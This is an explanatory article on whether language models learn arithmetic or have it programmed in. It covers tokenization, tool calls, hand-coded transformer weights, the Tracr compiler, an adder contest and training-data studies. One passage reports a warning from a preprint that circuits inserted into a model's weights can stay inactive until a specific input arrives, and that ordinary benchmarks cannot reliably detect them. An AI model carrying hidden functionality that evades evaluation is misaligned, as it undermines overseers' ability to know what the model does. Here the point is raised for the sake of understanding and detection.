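# Whether language models learn arithmetic or are programmed to do it, and how to check

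## What would it mean for arithmetic to be learned rather than programmed?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and all of them will answer a sum that a user types in. The best are now very accurate. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and multiplications of numbers up to 20 digits long. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. None of the three got a multiplication wrong.

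People disagree about where such answers come from. A model could have learned to calculate during training, its makers could have built arithmetic into it, or it could pass the sum to an ordinary calculator and copy out the result. These explanations overlap because they address both where the calculation happens and how the mechanism for it came to exist.

### From text to answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or a few digits. A number may be one token or several, so 74829 might be split into 748 and 29. The model converts the tokens into lists of numbers and runs them through a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on stored numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. One run of the network, from the input to a prediction of the next token, is called a forward pass. Software outside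 the network picks a token from the prediction, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of several tokens takes several forward passes. A network with random weights performs just as many multiplications but produces nonsense, so performing them is not enough to let a model multiply the numbers a user gives it.

Training sets the weights. Over an enormous body of text, the training software repeatedly gives the network a passage, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real token more likely. If the text contains "17 + 25 = 42", the software adjusts the weights toward "42" in the same way that it adjusts them toward "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Developers then usually train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. They may also add reinforcement learning,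 in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from one moment in training. Some developers publish the final weights, which makes the model open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

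### Where the calculation happens

Internal arithmetic takes place inside a model's forward passes, without written working or tools. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models of the time. Those that answered with little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition but poor at multiplication, division and powers. On these harder tasks, none scored above 60% on a measure that is roughly the share of digits correct before the first error.

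With written reasoning, the model first writes intermediate steps as tokens, and each step becomes input for the next. A vendor may hide these steps from the user. Kreitner and colleagues got much better results this way, but a single calculation used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, and they could not rule out hidden tool use by the closed models.

A tool call moves the calculation out of the network. In *Tool use*, a University of Cambridge programming tutorial, GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, incorrectly gave 1393936 for 1056 × 1316 when it had no tools. The tutorial then adds a short function that multiplies two numbers and describes it to the model. The model writes only the function's name and the two numbers. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the correct product, 1389696, to the model's input, and the model repeats it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that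 Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution still got some additions wrong, because it failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

### How the mechanism came to exist

A pocket calculator is a clear example of programmed arithmetic, because engineers chose its procedures and wrote them in. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses it as an example of a device that is capable by design. By contrast, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small language model on binary addition and multiplication by next-token prediction, and it solved problems outside its training data.

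Whether a model does arithmetic in its weights or with a tool doesn't show whether the arithmetic was learned or programmed. A person or a compiler can work out weights that carry out a chosen procedure, with no learning from data. In *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) attached networks with such hand-coded weights to a trained language model. Tool use, meanwhile, usually involves some learning. In *Calc-X and Calcformers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 300,000 examples of reasoning with a calculator and trained models on them. The models learned when to call the calculator and what to send it, but programmers wrote the code that does the calculation.

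In Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, even the calculator is largely a trained network. When a reply needs an exact number, the model writes a short program and pauses. Hand-written software then directs a small network as it fills in the digits on a sheet, one step at a time, and the result goes back into the reply.

| Where the calculation happens | Mechanism from training | Mechanism made by hand |
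|---|---|---|
| Inside forward passes | The small model of Maltoni and Ferrara, trained on binary sums | The hand-coded addition and subtraction networks of Weng and colleagues |
| In written steps | Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that Mohsenvand tested with written reasoning | GPT-3.5 with a prompt that lays out the carrying procedure, which Weng and colleagues used for comparison |
| In an outside tool | Sketchpad: training taught both the call and the digit steps | The models of Kadlčík and colleagues: training taught the call, a programmer wrote the calculation |

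Several of these systems combine learned and programmed parts. GPT-3.5 needs trained weights to follow the steps in its prompt, and Sketchpad needs its hand-written software. Whether a mixed system counts as learned or programmed depends on which part is meant.

### Two senses of "emergent"

In the broad sense, an emergent ability is one that nobody specifically built or trained for. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, use a narrower sense: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that academic papers use this narrower definition most. Three-digit addition is a common example, though researchers dispute whether such abilities appear as abruptly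 as they seem to.

Either of the two senses can apply without the other. A skill that nobody aimed for can improve smoothly as models get larger. A developer who trains larger and larger models only on sums might also see a sudden jump in the skill they were training for.

Krakauer and colleagues find both uses too loose. They argue that a claim of emergence needs evidence from inside the network that it uses a compact representation, and that an observer can use this representation to predict the network's behaviour without following every weight. Test scores cannot provide this evidence, even when they rise suddenly.

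### From design choice to explicit programming

Developers make many choices that help a model with numbers, and most of them fall well short of programming arithmetic. The mildest is how to split numbers into tokens. The designer supplies a rule for cutting up text, and the model learns everything it can do with the pieces during training. The rule contains no instructions for addition, but it does affect the model's mistakes. Bie and colleagues gave several models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and asked for only the sum. GPT-5, whose tokens hold three digits, did better when the length was a multiple of three and no short token was left over. When GPT-4o, which splits numbers the same way, misaligned two numbers, it was most often off by three places. The Gemini 2.5 models, which appear to give each digit its own token, were most often off by one.

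Special number embeddings go further. An embedding is the list of values by which a token enters the network. Training normally sets it, but some designers compute it from the number by a formula. The simplest of these, xVal, takes one learned list and multiplies it by the number's value, so training still has nearly everything to do. FoNE, another encoding that Kreitner and colleagues analyse, turns a number *x* into a set of angles, one for each power of ten in a chosen range:

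F(*x*) = [e^(2πi · 10^*k* · *x*)], for a range of whole numbers *k*

Multiplying the encodings of two numbers entry by entry adds their angles and gives the encoding of their sum, F(*x* + *y*) = F(*x*) ⊙ F(*y*). For 7 + 5, the angles at *k* = −1 are 0.7 and 0.5 of a full turn. They add up to 1.2 turns, which is the same angle as 0.2 and gives the final digit of 12. At *k* = −2, the angles are 0.07 and 0.05, which add up to 0.12. Neither calculation requires carrying. The network must still learn to combine the entries this way, but the designer has removed most of the difficulty.

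FoNE has no such shortcut for multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues prove that each angle of a product depends on information spread across both encodings, and that the work is equivalent to multiplying polynomials. Their own encoding, BitTokens, gives the network the binary digits that computers normally use to store decimal numbers, and the network must learn the operations in training. Small models learned the basic operations almost perfectly. How much of the arithmetic an encoding supplies therefore depends on the operation. FoNE nearly supplies addition, but for multiplication it does little more than represent the numbers.

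Synthetic arithmetic examples do not change the network's design. The designer generates problems with their correct answers, and training has to find weights that reproduce those answers. Maltoni and Ferrara's model learned this way. How much of the rule the examples supply depends on how much of the task they cover. There are about 10^20 ways to pair two numbers of up to ten digits, so a training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them, and a network that gets nearly all of them right must have learned something more general than a list of answers. Sketchpad's network, by contrast, trained on all 2,446 single steps that its procedures can ever reach. It got 12 of them right before this training. These examples make up the complete rule, so a network could pass by memorizing them.

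In reinforcement learning on arithmetic, the designer supplies problems and a program that checks the final answers. The checker contains programmed arithmetic, but it gives the model no worked solutions, so the model has to get any useful intermediate steps from earlier training or from trial and error. The reward can also teach a model to use a tool rather than to calculate. Sketchpad learned when to call its sheet partly from a reward for replies that quoted the sheet's result. In Mohsenvand's tests, it called the sheet in 98.9% of the cases that required it, compared with 80.9% for the original model with four examples in its prompt. An earlier attempt, with a stricter reward and a different mix of tasks, called it in 79.4%.

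In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) put a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, by inserting a module after an early layer. One trained part of the module extracts the numbers and the operation from the network's internal values. Fixed code then performs the operation on the graphics chip. Another trained part feeds the result into the tokens that follow, through learned gates that can stay near zero when the text contains no arithmetic problem. Training cannot send corrections backwards through the fixed code, so Dietz and Klakow labelled each training problem with its operation and numbers and trained the first part directly on those labels.

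The modified model scored 98% to 99% on BigBench Arithmetic, a test with numbers of up to five digits, without writing any steps or calling any tool. A version without the calculator stopped improving once it had learned the answer format. The arithmetic happens inside the model, but the part that calculates is as programmed as a pocket calculator. Only hand-coded weights are closer to explicit programming, because a person writes the procedure into the weights themselves.

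### A working criterion

The rules of a public contest can serve as a test of whether a model learned arithmetic. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a ranking of the smallest transformers (the network design behind most current language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. The code that runs the model must be generic, so that anyone could load different weights and use the same code for a different task. Code that loops over digits or stores a carry disqualifies an entry. The rules also define trained weights as those produced by a general learning algorithm, one that would work with any model and any data.

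Together, these rules mean that a model has learned arithmetic if generic code runs it, no part of the code or the network's design contains arithmetic-specific logic, and a general learning procedure set its weights. The last condition is necessary because a model with hand-coded weights can meet the other two. The smallest trained network in the ranking has 62 parameters (essentially its weights), and the smallest hand-coded one has 10. Both add correctly when run by generic code.

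In Dietz and Klakow's calculator module, arithmetic is programmed rather than learned. The code that adds and multiplies would still be there if the modified Llama were loaded with weights for translation. Training only taught the model to operate the calculator.

Sketchpad is partly learned and partly programmed. A general learning procedure set the network's weights, but the software around it lays out each problem and moves from column to column. That software would be useful only for arithmetic even if the network had different weights. In long multiplication, the network's output selects the next operation, so the network has learned some of the method as well as the digits. For division, the software follows a textbook algorithm by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, with an outer loop supplied by the programmer.

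Number encodings are hard to classify under the criterion. FoNE's formula is part of the network's design and handles much of what addition requires, but it doesn't add numbers itself and would work equally well for reading prices or dates, so it should probably pass. Still, a model that adds well with FoNE is weaker evidence of what training can find than one that adds well from plain digits.

### Does targeted training count?

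Even when a model meets all three conditions, people may still disagree about whether its arithmetic is emergent. On the strict view, it isn't if the model was trained on targeted arithmetic data. The best support for this view comes from Krakauer and colleagues, who see little reason to call a behaviour emergent when extensive training in effect programs it into a network. By that standard, arithmetic is not emergent in Maltoni and Ferrara's model or the 62-parameter adder, nor would it be in a chatbot trained on sums with reinforcement learning.

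On the permissive view, any procedure that a network acquired by learning counts, whatever the data. Papailiopoulos is similarly permissive about what counts as trained, and he encourages contestants to experiment with data formats and the order of the examples. His rules also require carrying to "emerge" as the model writes its answer, even in hand-coded entries, so "emerge" can describe a procedure that wasn't learned at all.

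The strict view preserves an interesting claim, that a general process can produce a skill nobody aimed at, but it is hard to apply. Ordinary web text contains school worksheets and price lists, and a developer who selects mathematical pages has aimed at arithmetic to some degree. Krakauer and colleagues also argue that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language already contains, so very few of a language model's skills might qualify. The permissive view is easier to apply, but it makes "emergent" mean little more than "learned".

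The permissive line is more useful for deciding whether arithmetic was learned or programmed. Even when the training set is full of sums, training has to find the weights, and usually the method as well. The strict line matters when someone claims that a model's arithmetic was a surprise. If a vendor says that nobody programmed its model to add, and a critic replies that the model trained on millions of sums, both can be right.

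## Can arithmetic be written into a model's weights by hand?

Yes, a person can use pencil and paper to turn the school method for addition into model weights. In 2026, researchers reported putting such weights into working language models. Finding arithmetic in a model's weights therefore doesn't prove that the model learned it.

### One column of a sum

The school method handles one column at a time. Call the two digits *a* and *b*, and add whatever came over from the column to the right:

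*s* = *a* + *b* + carry-in

A neural network can do the rest with ReLU, one of its simplest operations. ReLU(*x*) equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise.

carry-out = ReLU(*s* − 9) − ReLU(*s* − 10)

digit = *s* − 10 × carry-out

When *s* is 9 or less, both ReLU terms are 0, so the carry-out is 0. When *s* is 10 or more, the first term is 1 larger than the second, so the carry-out is 1. For 47 + 38, the units column gives *s* = 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, so the carry-out is 6 − 5 = 1 and the digit is 15 − 10 = 5. The tens column gives *s* = 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the carry-out is 0, the digit is 8, and the answer is 85. The constants in these two formulas are the network's weights, and finding them requires no data.

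In a transformer, the 7 and the 8 start at different places in the text, and attention combines them. For each token, attention takes a weighted average of values from that token and earlier ones. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at the current token matches a "key" computed at each token in the average. A designer can make the key depend on the column. If both numbers have ten digits and one plus sign stands between them, digits in the same column are always 11 tokens apart, so a position code that repeats every 11 tokens gives them the same key. Attention then returns (*a* + *b*)/2, and the next step doubles it. Three of the hand-coded networks in the contest run by Papailiopoulos use a code with this period.

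Carrying is harder, because the model outputs only digits and the carried 1 appears nowhere in the text. If the model writes the last digit first, it can recover the carry from the column it just finished. After it writes 5 for the units, 7 + 8 − 5 = 10, so that column carried a 1. In general, *a* + *b* − digit is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it didn't, and two more ReLUs can tell these cases apart. Each digit then depends only on its own column and the previous one. A model that writes the first digit first, the usual order for writing numbers, must write the 8 in 85 before the 5. For 9999999999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on all ten columns.

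One way around this is to weight digits by powers of ten. For the tens column of 47 + 38, the network would compute 4.7 + 3.8 = 8.5, and the whole-number part already includes the carry. A 36-parameter entry in the contest gets these weights from attention that shrinks tenfold with each token of distance. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu sketches a similar design that replaces attention with convolution, a fixed weighted sum over neighbouring positions. It needs three weights in the ratio 0.01 : 0.1 : 1 and five ReLU units. Because it covers only three columns at a time, it misses some long carries, and Liu expects it to get 99.5% of random sums right.

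### Compilers for transformers

A compiler can do this work for longer procedures. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions match the operations a transformer can perform. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights, as Goworek, Hickey and colleagues explain in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

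RASP has two main kinds of instruction. The first applies the same calculation separately at every position. The second is a pair, *select* and *aggregate*: *select* marks which positions each position should draw on, and *aggregate* averages the values found there. Take 47 and 38, entered as the four tokens 4 7 3 8 with positions 0 to 3. In simplified notation, three lines find the column sums:

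1. column = position mod 2
2. same = select(column, column, equal)
3. *s* = 2 × aggregate(same, digit)

Line 1 gives the columns 0 1 0 1. Line 2 pairs the 4 with the 3, the 7 with the 8, and each digit with itself. In line 3, the averages are 3.5 and 7.5, and doubling them gives 7 and 15.

To compile the program, Tracr first works out which values each variable can take and reserves space for them in the list of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. It then turns the instructions into network components. *Select* and *aggregate* together become one attention unit, whose queries and keys match when the columns are equal. Instructions that work on each position separately become feedforward units, the parts of a layer that handle one token at a time.

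Finally, Tracr puts the components in order. Attention comes before the feedforward part in each layer, and it can't match the columns until they have been computed. The first layer's feedforward part therefore computes the columns, the second layer's attention averages the digits, and the second layer's feedforward part doubles the result. Further instructions would apply the ReLU rule and move the carries left.

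ALTA, a later language and compiler by Shaw and colleagues (2024), adds loops. It can produce a transformer that runs the same layer repeatedly, which suits carrying because each run can process one more column. The same weights can then handle longer numbers if the layer runs more times.

Arithmetic is unusually well suited to being written into weights by hand, because people can state the whole procedure. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write out small networks' weights directly, without tools. Its networks for a simple video game played well, and they behaved so much like compiled programs that two models translated one of them back into Python code that made the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Nobody can write down a comparable procedure for recognising handwritten digits, and on that task Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy,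 compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

### AdderBoard

Papailiopoulos's AdderBoard contest shows how small a hand-coded adder can be and how it compares with a trained one. It grew out of an experiment in which he asked two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people then joined in.

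The rules are meant to ensure that the model does the arithmetic, rather than the program that runs it. The code must be generic, and the model must have at least one attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. Contestants may choose the input format and reverse the digits, as long as the format is fixed and doesn't encode the answer. The test set has the same 10,000 random pairs for everyone, plus ten edge cases such as the longest possible carries. An entry needs at least 99% accuracy.

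The April 2026 copy of the ranking lists hand-coded and trained networks separately. The 10-parameter network leads the hand-coded list and the 62-parameter network leads the trained list, both with scores of 100%. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 problems right, but that network isn't on the April list.

These counts depend on the rules. AdderBoard counts a shared weight once and doesn't count fixed position codes. A second contest on the same task, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts fixed numbers stored in the network, so an AdderBoard entry could have a higher count there. Paradigm also generates the answers with its own software, which makes it harder for contestants to hide arithmetic in the code.

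### Why training misses small solutions

A hand-coded adder proves that a network of that size can represent addition, but not that training would find the same weights. Training adjusts weights in small steps, and if a solution depends on several exact values at once, moving partway toward them may barely reduce the error. In the carry rule, for example, the two ReLU terms must cancel exactly.

According to Liu, training has trouble finding weights in ratios like 1:10:100, and a ReLU unit can get stuck at 0, where training no longer changes it. The network Liu trained needed 181 parameters, far more than the hand-made sketch. With the extra parameters, training found weights in roughly the ratio 1:10:100.

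The choice of training examples also matters. A column passes on an incoming carry only if its two digits add to 9, which happens for one random pair in ten. Seven such columns in a row occur about once in ten million, so random training data contains almost no long carries. Zarechnev and Claude added many more early in training, then phased them out on a fixed schedule. Their 74-parameter network then learned to add from all three random starting points. A 75-parameter version, trained with fewer long carries and a different schedule, had worked from only about one start in ten. Three starts are a small sample, but the two networks were nearly identical and differed mainly in their training.

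Zarechnev and Claude calculate that a trained network needs 1.43 times as many parameters as a hand-coded one, comparing their 57 parameters with about 40. Their network is nearly six times the size of the 10-parameter entry. Neither ratio is fixed, because the trained record fell from 6,080 parameters to 57 as people improved the designs and the training. Some of those improvements came from hand-coded networks. Zarechnev and Claude borrowed a way of sharing weights within attention from a hand-coded adder, so even the trained networks rely partly on the work of people who already knew how to solve the problem.

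### Arithmetic inserted into language models

The AdderBoard networks can only add. Putting an adder into a model that also handles language is harder, because addition and language processing must share one network without interfering with each other.

Earlier methods used training to connect compiled networks to a language model. Weng and colleagues wrote rules in RASP and compiled them into separate networks, which take over the language model's output when a rule applies. The compiler set the weights that do the arithmetic, and training set the weights that connect these networks to the language model. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained all of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on examples of a task while pushing its internal values towards those of a compiled program. Such a network is trained in the sense that training sets every weight, but programmed in the sense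 that its designers choose the procedure beforehand.

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, a preprint dated November 2026, Sah (2026) claims to add arithmetic to a language model without training. The preprint describes circuits that add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, though they can multiply two numbers only if the pair doesn't have too many digits in total. Sah inserted the circuits into two open-weight models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

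Both models represent each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, which every layer updates. Sah adds 1,140 entries to this list in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and builds the calculator in them. The weights for the old entries are unchanged, apart from a correction for the extra length. The new part has about 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, equal to 0.036% and 0.057% of the original models' parameters. In the ordinary storage format, widening Granite increases its parameter count from 3.66 billion to 7.23 billion, but nearly all the added parameters are zeros. Sah also offers a compact format that leaves the zeros out.

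The main obstacle is normalization. Before each step, a modern language model rescales the whole list of numbers to a standard size, and the scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold. A column sum of 15 might become 0.3 or 60, so a rule that tests whether the sum exceeds 9 would fail. Tracr's networks avoid this problem because they don't rescale.

Sah's solution is to store a 1 next to each value. If the model multiplies everything by an unknown factor λ, the sum becomes λ*s* and the 1 becomes λ, but their ratio is still *s*. The network has no instruction for division, so Sah gets the ratio from an identity:

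(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−e^*u* · *r*) · (−e^*u* · *v*) d*u* = *v*/*r*

The integral runs over all values of *u*. SiLU, which both models already use, is a smooth function similar to ReLU, *v* is the rescaled value, and *r* is the rescaled 1. A row of neurons with evenly spaced values of *u* approximates the integral, and the spacing causes an error of less than one part in 100,000.

The extra length also changes how the original entries are normalized, because Granite now averages over 3,700 numbers rather than 2,560. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the original scaling weights by √(2560/3700), or about 0.83. Without the correction, Granite's score on a test of science exam questions fell by 19 percentage points and Qwen's fell by 54.

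Sah's headline results on 1,200 problems are 99.17% for Granite and 100% for Qwen, but these scores cover only the part of the answer that the circuit produces. When the first whole number in the model's reply must be right, the scores are 97.08% and 99.50%, which are fairer to compare with the unmodified models' 15.67% and 47.33%. On a stricter measure, Granite drops to 90.75% because it sometimes adds decimal digits after a correct answer. Sah is the only author and ran all the tests, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

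*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), another single-author preprint from the same month, supports the general claim with a different method. Rivadeneira Quintero gave Claude Code 50 chances to run a small Qwen2.5 model and asked it to write an adder into the weights. The agent could design the weights with ordinary calculations, but it could not train the model or fit weights to example answers. It succeeded in all ten sessions, five with each of two models. Every adder got all 3,000 test problems right, with numbers of up to 30 digits, although the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained a small add-on for the larger model on 25,600 examples. With the add-on, the model solved 91.5% of problems with numbers of up to 12 digits and none with numbers above 20 digits.

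One of these adders closely follows the school method. It has 330 new neurons and 90 new attention units across six layers. Some check that the prompt has the expected wording and measure how long the numbers are. Others fetch the two digits of the current column. Because the model writes its answer from left to right, other units identify which columns to the right produce a carry (a sum of 10 or more) and which would pass one on (a sum of 9). The last layer adds the carry and selects the digit.

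This adder can look only a limited distance to the right, and the reports from all ten sessions mention such a limit. Depending on the session, a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can produce a wrong answer. The test didn't catch this because random numbers rarely contain such runs. So programmed arithmetic can fail in rare cases, and people might take those failures as a sign of imperfect learning.

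In all ten sessions, the agent added new parts without changing the original weights, which may be why it succeeded where others have struggled. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models program weights, found that the models could write small control networks from scratch but could not yet repair large language models without causing serious damage elsewhere. For the adder that Rivadeneira Quintero checked most thoroughly, the modified model's predictions on about a million tokens of unrelated text were identical to the original's.

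Both preprints describe arithmetic done inside the model. By the working criterion, this arithmetic is programmed, because no learning procedure set the weights that do the calculation. Testing only the answers could easily miss this, and Sah warns that ordinary benchmarks cannot reliably reveal a circuit that stays inactive until it gets the right input.

A vendor would have little reason to add arithmetic in this way, at least to a small model. Rivadeneira Quintero estimated the benefit using a perfect external calculator for sums and differences, which raised the larger Qwen2.5 model's score on word problems with big numbers only from 23.5% to 28.25%. The inserted adder is even more limited because it responds only to questions of the form "What is *a* + *b*? Reply with only the final number." A user who asks for the same sum in different words gets the original model's answer.

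## Does arithmetic appear through training alone?

Hand-coded adders show that weights can hold arithmetic, but not that ordinary training puts it there. Since 2020, when OpenAI tested GPT-3 on simple sums, researchers have debated whether it does. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its training text included many web pages.

### GPT-3's sums

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues put several solved examples in the prompt before each new problem. These examples help a model recognise the task but don't change its weights. With them, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. The other figures below come from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

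| Problem | No solved examples | Several solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

To check whether GPT-3 was copying answers from its training text, Brown and colleagues searched that text for their test problems. They found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Such a search can miss a sum that appears in a table or in unusual wording, but the matches cover less than 1% of the additions, so copied answers can't explain a score of 80%. But the steep fall in accuracy on longer numbers suggests that GPT-3 had not learned the school method, which works just as well for five columns as for three.

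GPT-3 may also have recalled some sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, but gave the same answer for 12345678 + 8765432, which is 21111110. The paper guesses that this happened because the first sum is common on the internet and the second isn't, but the guess is based on a single pair of sums.

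Much smaller models now do far better. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored between 93% and 100% on addition at every length from one digit to six. Meta hasn't released the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra arithmetic in that data.

### Common and rare numbers

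If a model has learned a general method, its accuracy shouldn't depend much on how often a number appeared in training. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B and two smaller models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published the models' training text. They counted how often each number appeared in the text, then gave the models 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50.

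With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems and 88.2% of addition problems right. It did better when the first number in the problem was common in its training data. The accuracy gap between the most common and least common tenths of first numbers was 77.6 percentage points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition. When Razeghi and colleagues instead ranked multiplication problems by how often the first number and the answer appeared within five words of each other, the gap was 89.9 points.

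These gaps are strong evidence that GPT-J has no reliable general method for multiplication, but weaker evidence that it memorised answers. The main ranking is based on how often a number such as 24 appears in the training text, not how often 24 × 18 = 432 appears. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by almost any method. Even the numbers classed as rare appeared millions of times.

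A model could also have a sound method but represent some numbers poorly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that errors in addition and subtraction often involved numbers whose value could not be read correctly from their embeddings. Adjusting those embeddings to fit the pattern of the others improved the arithmetic. If rarer numbers tend to have worse embeddings, even a model that calculates will make more mistakes with them.

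In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies themselves instead of only measuring correlations. They tested models with 163 million parameters on comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models usually picked the country they had seen more often. When the researchers made all countries about equally common in the text, this tendency was much weaker and the models learned to compare correctly sooner. With ordinary frequencies, the tendency faded but never quite disappeared, even in models that had learned the right method. GPT-J's results could reflect a similar mixture of correct method and frequency bias.

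### Sudden jumps and how to score them

In the narrower sense used by Wei and colleagues, an ability such as addition is "emergent" if it appears suddenly in larger models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring can create this impression. Researchers usually count a sum as correct only if every digit is right, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense.

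Suppose that a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability *p*^5:

| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy for five-digit answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

From the second row to the third, accuracy per digit rises by only 15 points, but accuracy for whole answers rises by about 45. A model whose accuracy per digit rises steadily, or even at a slowing rate, can therefore seem to improve suddenly when whole answers are scored.

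The formula is a simplification, because one missed carry can spoil several digits. It also doesn't fit GPT-3 very well. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit sums right, which implies an accuracy of about 93% per digit, ignoring the extra digit in some answers. At that rate, it should have got about 69% of five-digit sums right, but it got 9.3%. Its accuracy per digit must have been lower on longer sums, so the scoring explains only part of the drop.

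Accuracy can also jump when the amount of training data increases but the model stays the same size. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained a small model on three-digit addition with the digits of the answer reversed, so that it wrote the units first. Its accuracy jumped to 100% at around 2,500 training examples. With the digits in the usual order, accuracy did not jump, and it remained lower than with reversed digits even when the model had more examples.

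Both sides of this dispute are discussing how the scores of trained models change with size, which doesn't show whether arithmetic was programmed. A sudden improvement between two versions of a model could mean that training crossed a threshold, that the developer added a large set of worked sums, or that someone inserted an adder. A smooth improvement could come from a little more arithmetic data in each version. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to know what happened during training.

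### Inside one training run

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested ten checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the research institute Ai2. After the main training phase, which used about 4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, the model had 2% accuracy on their addition task. Accuracy rose to 37% in a final phase that used about 51 billion tokens of curated text, roughly 1% of all the training text.

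Li and Subramani think the curated text is the likely cause. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) also fell during the final phase, and lowering it often improves a model whatever the text contains.

According to Ai2's report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), mathematical material made up 20.8% of the mix in the final phase, including 11 million tokens of bare calculations such as "77 * 14 = 1078", each combined with various prompts. These calculations made up only about 0.02% of the mix, but Ai2 found that such data greatly reduced calculation mistakes in the model's written reasoning.

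Most of the mathematical material, about 6.5 billion tokens, consisted of school word problems whose original solutions were short computer programs. Ai2 added the value of each variable to the code, and another language model rewrote the result in ordinary language. So conventional software had effectively done much of the arithmetic in OLMo 2's training examples. The model still had to learn from those examples, since none of that software went into its weights.

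Ai2 also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the text from that of the learning rate. It took a 7-billion-parameter model after the main phase of training and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, with the same falling learning rate but different text in each run. It tested the resulting models on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Text in the extra training | Score on 200 word problems |
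|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.5% |
| Same mix as the main phase | 27.0% |
| Higher-quality web and reference text | 24.5% to 30.5% |
| The same, plus instructions and answers | 46.0% |
| The same, plus mathematical text | 52.0% |

The falling learning rate alone didn't improve results on these problems, so the choice of text mattered. But instructions with answers, which Ai2 hadn't selected for mathematics, gave most of the benefit that the mathematical text did. The model may already have been able to solve many of the problems and only needed practice in answering questions.

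Another Ai2 experiment supports the same conclusion. Training on word problems with solutions in code and the calculated values alongside lowered the score to 25.0%. Training on such problems after a language model had rewritten them in ordinary language raised it to 65.5%. The underlying arithmetic was much the same, so the form of the examples must account for a large part of the difference. Word problems also test reading and planning, so these results don't settle what happened to addition in the smaller model. A direct test would repeat the final phase of that model's training without the bare calculations.

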